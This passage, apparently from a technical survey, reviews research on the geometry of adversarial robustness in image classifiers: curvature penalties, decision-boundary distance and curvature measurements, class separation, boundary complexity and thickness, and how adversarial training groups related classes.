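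Flattening reduces clean accuracy, which fell by more than 11 points in both CURE networks. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) suggests a reason. Moving images along strongly curved directions changed the class scores of the networks it tested, while moving them along flat directions had almost no effect over a wide range. If networks use the curved directions to tell classes apart, penalizing curvature probably suppresses some useful information too.

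### Whether a flat loss means a flat boundary

The Hessian of the loss is not the curvature of the decision boundary. With two classes, let F be the correct class's score minus the other's, and p the probability the network gives the correct class. Differentiating the usual logarithmic loss twice gives

H = p(1 − p) ∇F∇Fᵀ − (1 − p) H_F

where H_F is the Hessian of F. Only the second term contains information about how the boundary bends. The first comes from the shape of the logarithmic loss, and it is there even if the boundary is perfectly flat. For a linear classifier with weight vector w, the loss at the boundary has an eigenvalue of ‖w‖²/4 in the direction of w. Doubling w and the bias quadruples that eigenvalue without moving the boundary at all.

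CURE's penalty is vulnerable to this problem because it uses a step roughly along the gradient, straight towards the boundary, while the boundary's curvature depends on how the scores change along the boundary. CURE could therefore reduce the Hessian partly by making the scores change more gradually, which is different from flattening the boundary. The high cosine after adversarial fine-tuning is also consistent with this reading, because if the boundary were flat, the remaining curvature of the loss would lie exactly along the gradient.

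The 2018 paper's evidence about the decision boundary is mostly visual, and its numerical profiles all concern the loss. The paper plots slices through the boundary around individual images. After adversarial fine-tuning, the boundary in these slices is flatter and further from the image. The slices make flattening of the boundary plausible, but each covers only two of the input space's 3,072 dimensions.

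### Whether the flat loss misled the attacks

A network can also appear robust because its gradients give poor directions for attacks, a problem known as gradient masking. This is a particular concern for a method like CURE, which directly manipulates the gradients. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore ran longer attacks on the CURE-trained WideResNet. Going from 20 steps to 100 lowered its robust accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. They also tried SPSA, an attack that estimates useful directions from the network's outputs rather than its gradients. SPSA left accuracy at 44.5%, so it was weaker than the gradient attack. It should have been stronger if the gradients had been misleading.

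Independent tests also show that most of CURE's robustness is real, though CURE is still less robust than the adversarially trained network. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks, including one that uses random search instead of gradients, and counts a network as fooled on an image if any of them succeeds. AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of the two CURE networks by 2.6 and 2.9 points, about the same as the 3.0-point drop for the adversarially trained network. By comparison, among the 49 networks in the main test, 13 dropped by more than 10 points and 8 by more than 30.

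Gradient masking cannot inflate a proof of robustness. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) trained small sigmoid networks with a curvature penalty and no adversarial examples. It then used bounds on their curvature to prove that networks with two, three and four layers would correctly classify 84.73%, 88.66% and 89.61% of images, respectively, under any change within the stated limit. Because the proof relies on these bounds, part of the penalty's benefit could be that it makes robustness easier to prove. These networks are also far smaller than a ResNet.

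### Finding fifty ways to the boundary

Paiton and colleagues measured the decision boundary directly in two ResNet-50 networks of identical design, one with standard training and one trained on adversarial changes of size 0.5. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that both networks classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that altered the label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They then repeated the search, requiring each new change to be at right angles to all the earlier ones, until they had 50.

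Keeping the directions perpendicular is difficult because pixel values must stay within an allowed range. Many earlier studies chose perpendicular directions and then clipped the pixel values to fit, but clipping changes a vector's direction. Paiton and colleagues checked two such methods on 100 images of handwritten digits and found that no pair of vectors was still perpendicular after clipping. In their own search, they treat the pixel range as a constraint from the start.

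The table gives the share of the 100 images whose boundary was further away than each ℓ2 distance, in the first (nearest) and tenth directions. Each share is the accuracy given in the paper's appendix divided by the network's overall accuracy.

| Further away than | Standard, 1st | Standard, 10th | Adversarial, 1st | Adversarial, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 88% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 11% | 88% | 100% |
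| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 72% | 96% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 81% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 19% |

Interpolating between the rows gives a median boundary distance of about 0.11 for the standard network and 0.84 for the adversarially trained one, which is between seven and eight times as far. In the tenth direction, the medians are about 0.17 and 1.5. For either network, an attacker who can't use the nine best directions therefore needs a change less than twice as long as in the best direction.

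The search is approximate, so the distances are upper limits. They can be checked against AutoAttack's results, which include an adversarially trained network with the same clean accuracy of 90.83%, apparently the same one. It kept 69.2% accuracy on the full test set for changes of length 0.5. The corresponding figure from the 100 images is 65.4%, so the search does not seem to have missed many close boundaries.

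These distances show that the boundary must bend or fold around the image to some extent, even after adversarial training. If it were a single plane, no direction at right angles to the shortest path would ever reach it. A ten-class network with only flat boundaries would have at most nine planes around an image, so an exact search without pixel limits would find at most nine directions. This search found 50 for every image.

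To examine the boundary between the 50 directions, Paiton and colleagues sampled 100 random mixtures of them per subspace and measured the distance to the boundary along each. The distance grew smoothly and slowly as they added directions, mostly over the first few. It varied less within the subspaces of the adversarially trained network. However, they excluded mixtures that met the boundary only beyond the allowed pixel range, which were up to 60% of the samples in some subspaces for the standard network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one. Those boundaries may well be more distant, so the true variation is probably larger than reported.

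Changing the network's design made much less difference than changing its training. In repeat measurements with a much larger network, WideResNet-70-16, the two standard networks had similar distances to the boundary. Of the two adversarially trained networks, the larger had its boundary further away, as its higher robust accuracy would suggest. Both CIFAR-10 designs are residual networks, so the comparison is weak evidence about very different designs. On MNIST, with five training runs of each kind, results varied less between runs than between images.

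### How the boundary itself bends

To measure curvature, Paiton and colleagues used 50 images and ten directions for each, and retrained the networks with a smoother function in place of the ReLU so that second derivatives would be meaningful. They computed the shape operator at each boundary point. This operator describes how an arrow of length 1, kept at right angles to the boundary, tilts as it moves a small step in any direction along the surface. The arrow doesn't tilt on a plane, while on a sphere of radius 10 it tilts by 0.1 radians per unit of distance in every direction. The operator's eigenvalues are the principal curvatures.

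Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures. Near images, the standard network's mean curvature tended to be negative, so on average the boundary bent away from the image. Adversarial training brought the curvatures closer to zero, flattening the boundary both between an image and its adversarial examples and between two test images. The effect was larger close to the images. The two networks differed more within the subspaces found by the search than in random subspaces. A repeat with the WideResNets gave largely consistent profiles but covered only ten images.

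This is the direct evidence of flattening that the 2018 study lacked. Some of the flattening could result from the greater distance to the boundary alone, because positive curvature can be at most 1 divided by that distance, and this limit falls from about 9 to 1.2 at the median distances. But the standard network's mean curvature was negative, so the lower limit does not require all of the change.

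*Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2018) had already found a negative mean when measuring the boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in two small standard networks. Most principal curvatures were close to zero, and the rest tended to be negative. Images also partly shared their strongly curved directions, since the boundary near new images was unusually curved along directions calculated from 100 training images.

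Paiton and colleagues question the formula behind such measurements. They tested the version printed in a later thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli, using spheres, whose principal curvatures all equal 1 divided by the radius. For a sphere of radius 10 in ten dimensions, each curvature should be 0.1, but the average error was about 150,000. The printed formula uses the gradient without first scaling it to length 1. A similar formula that scales it had an average error of only 0.01, exactly what one false zero among ten otherwise correct curvatures would cause. In 3,072 dimensions, one extra zero hardly matters. The earlier measurements may therefore be sound if the code scaled the gradient, and Paiton and colleagues accept that those measurements could be correct.

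### Are adversarial examples isolated pockets?

Most later evidence is against the early suggestion by Szegedy's group that adversarial examples might lie in small, isolated pockets of the wrong label scattered through the space around an image. Such pockets would explain why random noise so rarely produces an adversarial example, but a single flat boundary explains this equally well.

The measurements along the 50 directions are part of that evidence. Paiton and colleagues found that the distance to the boundary mostly changed smoothly from one direction to the next, whereas it should jump if adversarial examples lay in scattered pockets. They conclude that adversarial examples fill large continuous regions and that sharp spikes in the boundary don't cause them either.

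Attacks also keep working when the attacker can't change most of the pixel values. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) restricted attacks on an ImageNet network to randomly chosen pixel values. Success depended on the size limit ε and the share s of values the attacker could change, through the product ε · s^(1/q), where q is 1 for ℓ∞ limits and 2 for ℓ2 limits. An attacker who can change a quarter of the values needs a limit four times as large in ℓ∞, or twice as large in ℓ2, to succeed as often. A simple linear model gives the same formula. If success depended on hitting a few small pockets of adversarial examples, random restrictions should often make attacks impossible, instead of predictably increasing the limit they need.

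Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe another problem for the pocket theory, universal adversarial perturbations. Each is a single fixed change that fools a network on most images it is added to. To explain this, scattered pockets would have to lie in the same place relative to thousands of different photographs.

The 2018 study by Fawzi and colleagues tested whether each label covers one connected region. The researchers took pairs of inputs that an ImageNet network gave the same label and looked for a path between them along which the label never changed. They checked the midpoint, moved it back into the region if it had another label, and repeated the process on each half. In some pairs, one input was an ordinary photograph and the other was an adversarially altered picture of something else. With 1,000 pairs of each type, the results suggested that a path always exists, and the paths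 were on average only about 0.01% longer than a straight line. An altered picture that the network labels "puma" thus seems to belong to the same region as ordinary photographs of pumas.

Some evidence still supports a messier picture. Straight lines between images sometimes pass through regions with other labels, which is why the tiny detours were necessary. One line in the paper crosses four other regions. For ImageNet networks, a random blend of two images with the same label kept that label only about 80% of the time, and blends of more images kept it less often. All of these tests also check a finite number of points, so they could miss a small enough pocket. Isolated pockets may exist, but they are not needed to explain why attacks succeed, and they do not account for the patterns above.

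### What the measurements imply for random noise

The measured distances and curvatures suggest that adversarial training helps against random pixel noise mainly by moving the boundary farther from the images. This is an inference, since neither study separated the effects of distance and curvature under noise. It relies on the noise formula, which treats an image at distance r from a boundary with mean curvature κ as if its distance were r − ½σ²(d − 1)κ.

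Setting κ to zero gives an estimate based on distance alone. If distances are spread evenly between the rows of the table above, the shares there imply that noise at σ = 0.1 would change the label of roughly 17% of noisy copies for the standard network, but only 2% for the adversarially trained one.

Flattening the boundary should have the opposite effect, because the standard network's negative mean curvature protects it against noise. For the loss of that protection to cancel the gain in median distance, from 0.11 to 0.84, the standard network's mean curvature would have to be about −0.048 at this noise level. Paiton and colleagues plot the mean curvatures but do not tabulate them. Curvature that strong is unlikely, because Ford and colleagues found that standard networks' errors in noise mostly matched a flat boundary. At the noise levels where a network with a median distance of 0.11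 makes 1% errors, a curvature of −0.048 would have more than doubled the effective distance.

The formula is less reliable for the adversarially trained network. If the boundary is 0.84 away, noise with σ = 0.36 should cause errors only 1% of the time. At that noise level, a mean curvature of just +0.001, equal to that of a sphere with radius 1,000, would shorten the effective distance by about a quarter. A boundary that looks flat in a plot could still curve that much. This may be why Ford and colleagues found that their adversarially trained network tolerated less noise than its boundary distance implied, although they tested a different network.

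The formula also assumes that the boundary's bend continues out to where the noise lands. At σ = 0.1, the noise moves an image about 50 times the standard network's median boundary distance, far beyond the region where anyone has measured curvature. A proper test of the inference would measure noise errors and boundary distances on the same images, in networks whose curvature has been changed while their boundary distances stay the same.

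## How far apart the classes lie, and how complex a robust boundary must be

A classifier can only be robust if images of different classes are far enough apart. If a cat picture and a dog picture differ by 2ε or less, where ε is the attack size, an attacker can turn both into the same picture halfway between them, and no classifier can label both correctly. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured these distances in four datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). They call data r-separated if any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart.

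The table shows the smallest ℓ∞ distances found between images of different classes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Restricted ImageNet is a nine-class selection from ImageNet, shrunk here to 64 × 64 pixels.

| Dataset | Usual attack size ε | 2ε | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
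| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All four datasets pass, SVHN by the smallest margin. On the 0–255 scale, two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes always differ by at least 54 in some pixel value, while the usual attack changes each value by at most 8. The results exclude a few faulty images, namely an SVHN picture that appears twice, labelled "1" and then "5", and three Restricted ImageNet pictures that appear as both cat and dog. *OCCAM* (2024) reports that the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet are also separated under several distance measures.

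Separated classes need not form clusters in pixel space. The classes in CIFAR-10 are far enough apart for robust classification mainly because almost all its images are far apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues repeated their measurement after giving the images random labels. The average distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label was 0.479 with the real labels and 0.476 with random ones. With ten random labels, the nearest differently labelled image is usually the nearest image overall, so the nearest image of another class is hardly further away than the nearest image of any class. The smallest distance fell more, from 0.212 to 0.125, but this is still twice the distance needed for robustness to an attack of the usual size.

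### A robust classifier built from distances

If the classes are r-separated, a short proof gives a classifier that is always correct and tolerates any change shorter than r. With two classes, let D₊(x) be the distance from x to the nearest image that the positive class could contain, and D₋(x) the same for the negative class. Define

f(x) = (D₋(x) − D₊(x)) / 2r

and answer "positive" when f(x) is above zero.

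An image x in the positive class has D₊(x) = 0 and D₋(x) ≥ 2r, so f(x) ≥ 1. If an attacker moves x by a distance t, then by the triangle inequality each of the two distances changes by at most t, so f changes by at most 2t / 2r = t / r. This is less than 1 when t < r, so f stays positive and the classification stays correct. The same argument works for the negative class. With more than two classes, the classifier picks the nearest class.

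This classifier's output also changes gradually, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r, so the input must move at least 2r for the output to fall from 1 to −1. The proof works for any measure of distance. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106 in ℓ∞, or 27 on the 0–255 pixel scale, which is more than three times the usual attack size.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict on these datasets. They also trained ordinary networks on the test images to check that such networks can represent a classifier that is both accurate and robust. A wide residual network reached 99.99% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, which shows that it can fit those images robustly, but not that it could do the same for images it had never seen.

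### How steeply the outputs of trained networks change

The proof suggests that the outputs of robust networks should change gradually around images. To test this, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues ran a ten-step search around each test image for the change to the image, within the attack limit, that moved the outputs most relative to its size. They averaged the resulting ratios to get a local Lipschitz constant. The search can miss the largest ratio, so the true values may be higher.

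The table gives their CIFAR-10 results against an attack of size 0.031 that targets each wrong class in turn. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that adds a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on an image and on an altered copy.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Local Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
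| Standard | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 425.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7% | 22.0% | 19.2% | 28.5 |
| Local linearity | 91.4% | 15.9% | 14.6% | 94.7 |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 91.1% | 42.1% | 26.2 |
| TRADES, strong penalty | 84.5% | 89.5% | 46.1% | 13.1 |

The standard network's outputs changed about 16 times as steeply as those of the adversarially trained one. Among the other networks, steepness is a poor guide to robustness. The gradient penalty produced almost the same local Lipschitz constant as adversarial training but less than half the robust accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with a weak penalty had a constant of 2,145 and 79.5% robust accuracy, while the gradient penalty had a constant of 887 and 60.6% robust accuracy. The d / L rule predicts this, since tolerance depends on the correct class's lead as well as the steepness. Local linearity's low robust accuracy may be partly due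 to the researchers' own implementation, because the version that *SOAR* describes did far better under AutoAttack.

A larger problem is that the adversarially trained network withstood the attack on 91.1% of training images but only 42.1% of test images. Dropout, which switches off random activations during training to reduce overfitting, raised the robust accuracy of TRADES from 46.1% to 49.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.8% to 58.5% on SVHN. But with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell slightly, to 41.3%.

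### Whether anyone could learn such a classifier

The existence proof uses distances to every image that a class could contain, and nobody has all of those images. The proof would also apply to CIFAR-10 with random labels, which still passes the separation test. A robust classifier for those labels exists, but no method could learn it, because the training labels contain no information about the test labels.

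*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) proves that the same thing can happen even when an accurate classifier is very easy to learn. In its artificial problem, each input is a list of d numbers. The first d − 1 are randomly +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule φ assigns each combination a label of +1 or −1. The last number is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ.

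Reading the sign of the last number gives perfect accuracy, but an attacker can erase that sign with a change of size δ. Another classifier is robust: it rounds the first d − 1 numbers to +1 or −1 and applies φ. Learning φ is difficult because the label of each combination of signs is independent of all the others. With 50,000 training examples, the theorem uses d = 23, which gives 2²², or about 4.2 million, combinations. The examples cover at most 1.2% of them, and any learning method can only guess the rest, so its robust accuracy averages at most 50.6%.

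The classes in this problem are well separated, because two inputs with different labels must differ in at least one of the first 22 numbers, and therefore by at least 2. So separation guarantees that a robust classifier exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a realistic amount of data.

Enough data would solve the problem in principle. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) describes a proof that on r-separated data, nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the closest training example, become both accurate and robust as the number of examples grows without limit. Prach and Lampert estimate from the distances between CIFAR-10 images that such a classifier would need at least 10³¹ training images for a typical new image to lie within a distance of about 1 of one of them. Other methods may need far fewer, or more. *On the Geometry of Adversarial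 Examples* (2018) gives cases where nearest neighbours need exponentially fewer examples than a method that only ensures correct answers within a ball around each training image.

The artificial problem is a worst case, since real labels follow patterns that a network can learn. Prach and Lampert therefore looked for a similar structure in CIFAR-10. They ranked directions in pixel space by how much the images vary along them, from 1 (most) to 3,072 (least), and removed some of these directions from the images. They then trained a standard network and a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 on the resulting images. The last column gives the share of test images that the second network provably classifies correctly under any change of ℓ2 size up to 0.14.

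| Directions kept | Share of the variation | Standard network, accuracy | Lipschitz network, guaranteed robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

The last 2,560 directions contain only 2% of the variation, yet the standard network reached 85% accuracy using them alone. The Lipschitz network reached 9%, which is about chance with ten classes. Like the tiny last number in the artificial problem, these directions predict the label, but a small change can erase them. The first 16 directions are large enough to survive an attack but don't generalise well even without an attack. CIFAR-10 is less extreme than the artificial problem, because directions 17 to 512 are useful to both networks.

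Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set also raised guaranteed robust accuracy by about 5 points, while extra computation on the same images helped much less. The best result Prach and Lampert cite for this type of network is 78.1%, which another group reached with a million additional generated images. The network's design was not the obstacle, since by changing only the loss function, Prach and Lampert trained the same design to either 93.2% clean accuracy with no guaranteed robustness or 76.8% clean accuracy with 61.7% guaranteed robust accuracy.

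A network may also need to be much larger to be robust on new images than on its training images. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that a network can fit its training images robustly if its number of weights is proportional to the number of those images times d. For some well-separated problems, robustness on new images requires the number of weights to grow exponentially with d. If the images lie on a surface with only k dimensions, the growth depends on k instead. Prach and Lampert found that network size was not yet what limited robustness on CIFAR-10, because their networks fitted the training set robustly and failed only on new images.

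### When robustness needs a more complex boundary

A classifier flexible enough to draw a complex boundary can be robust without losing much accuracy. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove for two classes that a robust boundary can lie within a distance proportional to ε or √ε of the most accurate possible boundary, depending on how regular the most accurate boundary is. Their result does not limit how complex the robust boundary can be.

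Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, examined when the extra complexity becomes necessary. They define complexity as the number of flat pieces in the boundary. Because the ideal boundary is unknown, they could not count its pieces, so they asked when protecting a single image would force the boundary to bend.

For each training image, they took the d nearest images from another class, where d is the number of dimensions. In d dimensions, a single plane can separate one point from d others, except in special arrangements. They then found the blend of these neighbours (a weighted average of their pixel values) that was closest to the image, at a distance r′. Any plane with all the neighbours on one side also has all their blends on that side. So if an attacker can move the image by r′, far enough to reach the closest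 blend, and the altered image should keep its label, a single plane is no longer enough. The smallest r′ in the dataset is the threshold R*.

A two-dimensional example shows how this differs from r-separation. An image lies at (0, 1), and two neighbours from another class lie at (−3, 0) and (3, 0). Each neighbour is about 3.16 from the image, so a classifier can in principle be robust up to half that distance, 1.58. But the blend halfway between the neighbours, at (0, 0), is only 1 from the image, so the best straight boundary, the horizontal line at height 0.5, is 0.5 from the image. A circular arc of radius 2.7 that dips between the neighbours can be 1.2 from all three points.

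Kienitz and colleagues calculated both limits for four datasets, this time in ℓ2. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | Half the smallest distance between classes | Threshold R* |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.199 | 1.654 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.799 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.375 | 0.578 |
| SVHN | 0.788 | 0.255 |

For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the test does not show that robustness needs a more complex boundary. For CIFAR-10, a classifier can be robust to changes of length between 0.578 and 1.375, but only if its boundary is more complex near some images. Common attacks reach this range, since changing 340 of an image's 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a length of about 0.578. The extra complexity may be necessary for smaller changes too, because R* allows only the image to move. If its neighbours must be robust to the same changes, a single plane is enough only up to half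 of r′, as in the two-dimensional example.

To see whether trained networks have such boundaries, Kienitz and colleagues took thirteen published robust networks and also trained each design from scratch in the standard way. They tested both versions on the 132 CIFAR-10 blends that were less than 1.375 from their image. In the four designs they list in the main paper, the robust networks gave 79% to 94% of the blends the same label as the image, compared with 50% to 62% for the standard networks. Because each blend lies between images of another class, giving it the same label as its image normally requires a boundary that bends between those images.

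This supports their conclusion that robust networks learn more complex boundaries, but the evidence comes only from near a few unusual images. The standard networks also had bent boundaries at about half of these points, and no one counted the pieces of either boundary as a whole. The argument assumes that the network classifies the neighbours correctly. The robust and standard networks may also differ in their training data and settings.

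It is also unclear whether a network should keep the original label on these blends. Kienitz and colleagues looked at them and found that most were heavily blurred versions of the original image with no recognisable object. They argue that forcing a network to keep the label on such pictures is like training it on wrong labels. Adding such blends to the CIFAR-10 training set with the original image's label raised accuracy on images with Gaussian noise from 52.1% to 60.0%. However, it lowered accuracy on out-of-focus images from 69.1% to 64.7%, and also lowered accuracy on clean test images. Half the distance between classes may therefore overstate how much robustness a classifier should have, even though the proof based on it is correct.

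### How a boundary can be both flatter and more complex

Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattens the boundary, while Kienitz and colleagues found that it makes the boundary more complex. Both can be true, because curvature is local while complexity counts the pieces of the whole boundary. For example, a boundary made of widely spaced spheres of radius R has curvature 1/R under the measure that Fawzi and colleagues use, however many spheres there are.

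In an experiment by Yang, Khanna and colleagues, who introduced boundary thickness, the robust boundary was the more complex one. They placed points of two classes in the 81 squares of a chessboard, with gaps of 0.6 between the squares, and padded the data with noise to 100 dimensions. A network learned a chessboard-shaped boundary, which turns many corners but can be flat along the sides of each square. They then shifted each square up or down by 0.05 in a third direction. The network now learned a simpler boundary through the narrow gap in that direction, where a tiny change could cross it. As in Prach and Lampert's problem, a small but useful difference between the classes let the network separate them without learning the robust pattern.

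The extra bends may also be too rare and too gentle to appear in curvature measurements. CIFAR-10 has 450,000 combinations of a training image and another class, and only 132 of them have a blend closer than 1.375. Paiton and colleagues measured curvature near 50 test images, so they could easily have missed these places. The arc in the two-dimensional example has a curvature of about 0.37. If a CIFAR-10 boundary bent that much in one of its 3,071 directions and was flat in the others, its mean curvature would be only about 0.0001. However, neither group measured both curvature and complexity in the same networks, so this explanation is untested.

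### Boundary thickness and margin

Boundary thickness is the average length of the part of a line over which the gap between two classes' probabilities stays between two chosen levels. It is an alternative to margin, the more common measure, which is the smallest distance from any image in a dataset to the decision boundary. Yang, Khanna and colleagues show that margin is a special case of thickness. If the levels are 0 and 1 and each line runs from an image to its nearest boundary point, the thickness along that line equals the image's distance to the boundary.

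They compared boundary thickness and margin in adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks that differed in one setting at a time, such as the learning rate or when training stopped. Networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy and a smaller gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. Margin didn't distinguish more robust networks from less robust ones. The smallest distance from an image to the boundary was almost zero in every network, because a few images always lie very close to the boundary. The average distance over all images didn't distinguish the networks by robustness either.

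Boundary distance may still matter despite the poor result for its average. Robust accuracy depends on how many images lie further from the boundary than the attack size, and a few very distant images can make the average high even when that number is low. Each distance was also estimated along a single attack direction, so the figures may be inaccurate.

One way to thicken a boundary is mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images with the labels blended in the same proportions. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "70% cat, 30% dog". If a network fits such blends perfectly, the probability gap changes at a constant rate along the line between the two images. Suppose we divide the range of the gap, from −1 to 1, into bands of equal width. Yang, Khanna and colleagues prove that a constant rate makes the smallest share of the line covered by any band as large as possible.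 Each point on the line belongs to at most one band, so the bands cannot all cover more than an equal share, and a constant rate gives every band exactly that share.

The proof requires a perfect fit, which real networks may not reach, and mixup is not the only solution. An output that zigzags between the two labels several times can be just as thick overall, although each crossing is steeper and easier for an attacker to exploit.

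The researchers then developed noisy mixup, which sometimes replaces one of the two images with random noise and gives that noise its own label, "NONE". They compared it with ordinary mixup on ResNet-18 networks. In the table, the transferred attack is computed on a different network, and the direct attack takes 20 steps on the network itself. Both can change each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

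| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Common corruptions | Transferred attack | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mixup | 96.0% | 78.5% | 46.3% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10, noisy mixup | 94.4% | 83.6% | 78.0% | 11.7% |
| CIFAR-100, mixup | 78.3% | 51.3% | 37.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, noisy mixup | 72.2% | 52.5% | 60.1% | 1.5% |

Noisy mixup made the boundary thicker and improved accuracy on corrupted images and under transferred attacks, but it gave little protection against direct attacks. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under direct attack was 11.7%, compared with 36.3% for CURE, the flatness penalty, with the same network design and attack limit. However, CURE lowered clean accuracy much more than noisy mixup did.

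## Robust networks place related classes together

Bai and colleagues compared how adversarially trained and standard networks arrange images in feature space, which boundary measurements don't show. They found that adversarial training groups related classes, with cats near dogs and far from trucks. This separates animals from vehicles, but doesn't necessarily separate cats well from dogs.

### One weight vector per class

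A linear classifier has one list of weights per class, so comparing two classes only requires comparing two lists. Bai and colleagues reduced deep networks to this form. They removed the ReLUs and the batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations, and replaced max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small patch, with average pooling. They did not change the trained weights. The result is a chain of linear operations, which is equivalent to a single linear operation. For CIFAR-10, that operation has ten lists of 3,072 weights, plus a constant for each class.

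Multiplying out the convolution layers directly is impractical, so they recovered the vectors by backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training. They fed in an arbitrary image and computed the gradient of one class's score with respect to the pixels. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, and that gradient is its weight vector. Ten such passes gave w₁ to w₁₀. They then calculated the cosine of the angle between each pair:

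Cᵢⱼ = wᵢ · wⱼ / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖)

A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

In an adversarially trained VGG-16 network, the CIFAR-10 cosines formed two blocks. The four vehicle classes (airplane, car, ship and truck) had cosines close to 1 with each other, and so did the six animal classes. Cosines between animal and vehicle classes were close to −1. The pattern was much clearer than in the standard network. ResNet-18 networks gave similar blocks on three other datasets: STL-10, which also has four vehicle and six animal classes; a ten-class selection from Tiny ImageNet; and 20 CIFAR-100 classes from four groups, such as fish and flowers.

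These blocks show how the classes are grouped, but they don't measure how well the network tells them apart. Suppose an image has only two pixel values, and the weight vectors are (3, 1) for cat, (3, −1) for dog and (−3, 0) for truck. The cosine is 0.8 between cat and dog and −0.95 between cat and truck. Only the second weight distinguishes cats from dogs. Doubling it, to 2 and −2, makes the cat and dog scores differ more but lowers the cosine between their weight vectors to 0.38. A linear classifier that barely distinguishes the classes within each group should therefore produce strong blocks.

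Adding the same vector to every class's weight vector changes the cosines but not the classifier's answers. For example, adding (10, 0) to all three vectors changes every class's score by the same amount on any given image, but it brings all the cosines above 0.98. A shared vector like this probably doesn't explain the blocks, because the usual training loss never pushes all the scores up together, and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, removes most of any shared part.

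### Whether the linearised network resembles the original

A linearised network can behave very differently from the original. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) gives the absolute value of x, but without the ReLUs it computes x − x, which is always zero. The ReLUs in the original network switch off different units for different images, while the linearised version keeps every unit on. Removing batch normalisation changes the function further and isn't necessary for linearity, since after training each of these layers only multiplies by a fixed number and adds another. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the linearised network has limited capacity, and they offer an intuition rather than a proof for its link to the original.

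They therefore also checked the original networks, using the distances between class centres in feature space, scaled by the largest distance from each centre. In the adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, the centres of related classes were closer together than those of unrelated ones, and the distances showed the same blocks of classes as the cosines. The distances are better evidence than the cosines because they are measured in the features that the classifier uses.

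Dividing by the largest distance, however, removes information about the absolute distances. If cat is 2 from dog and 10 from truck, the scaled distances are 0.2 and 1, the same as if cat were 6 from dog and 30 from truck. A smaller scaled distance between cat and dog could therefore mean that cats and dogs moved closer together or that trucks moved away. Distances between centres also leave out how widely the images of each class spread around their centre, so two classes with distant centres can still overlap.

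Standard networks also group related classes to some extent, so adversarial training may strengthen an existing grouping. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, plotted the features of a standard ResNet-18 in two dimensions and found cats closer to dogs, birds and deer than to cars and trucks. They warn that this kind of plot can distort distances between far-apart classes.

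### A check on purely linear networks

Bai and colleagues also trained linear networks, which linearisation leaves unchanged. The adversarially trained network again showed the blocks. It correctly classified 29.21% of CIFAR-10 test images, and 20.80% under a 20-step attack. With standard training, the same design classified 39.53% correctly, but only 4.36% under attack. The robust network kept 71% of its accuracy under attack, compared with 11% for the standard one.

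A short calculation suggests why adversarial training produces blocks in a linear classifier. The lead of the correct class i over a rival j is (wᵢ − wⱼ) · x plus a constant. An attacker who can change every pixel value by up to ε can reduce that lead by exactly

ε · ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Every difference between two weight vectors therefore gives the attacker something to exploit. A large difference is worth keeping between animals and vehicles if simple pixel patterns separate them well. Between cats and dogs, a linear classifier gains little from the difference, so training to resist attacks shrinks it and the two vectors become more alike.

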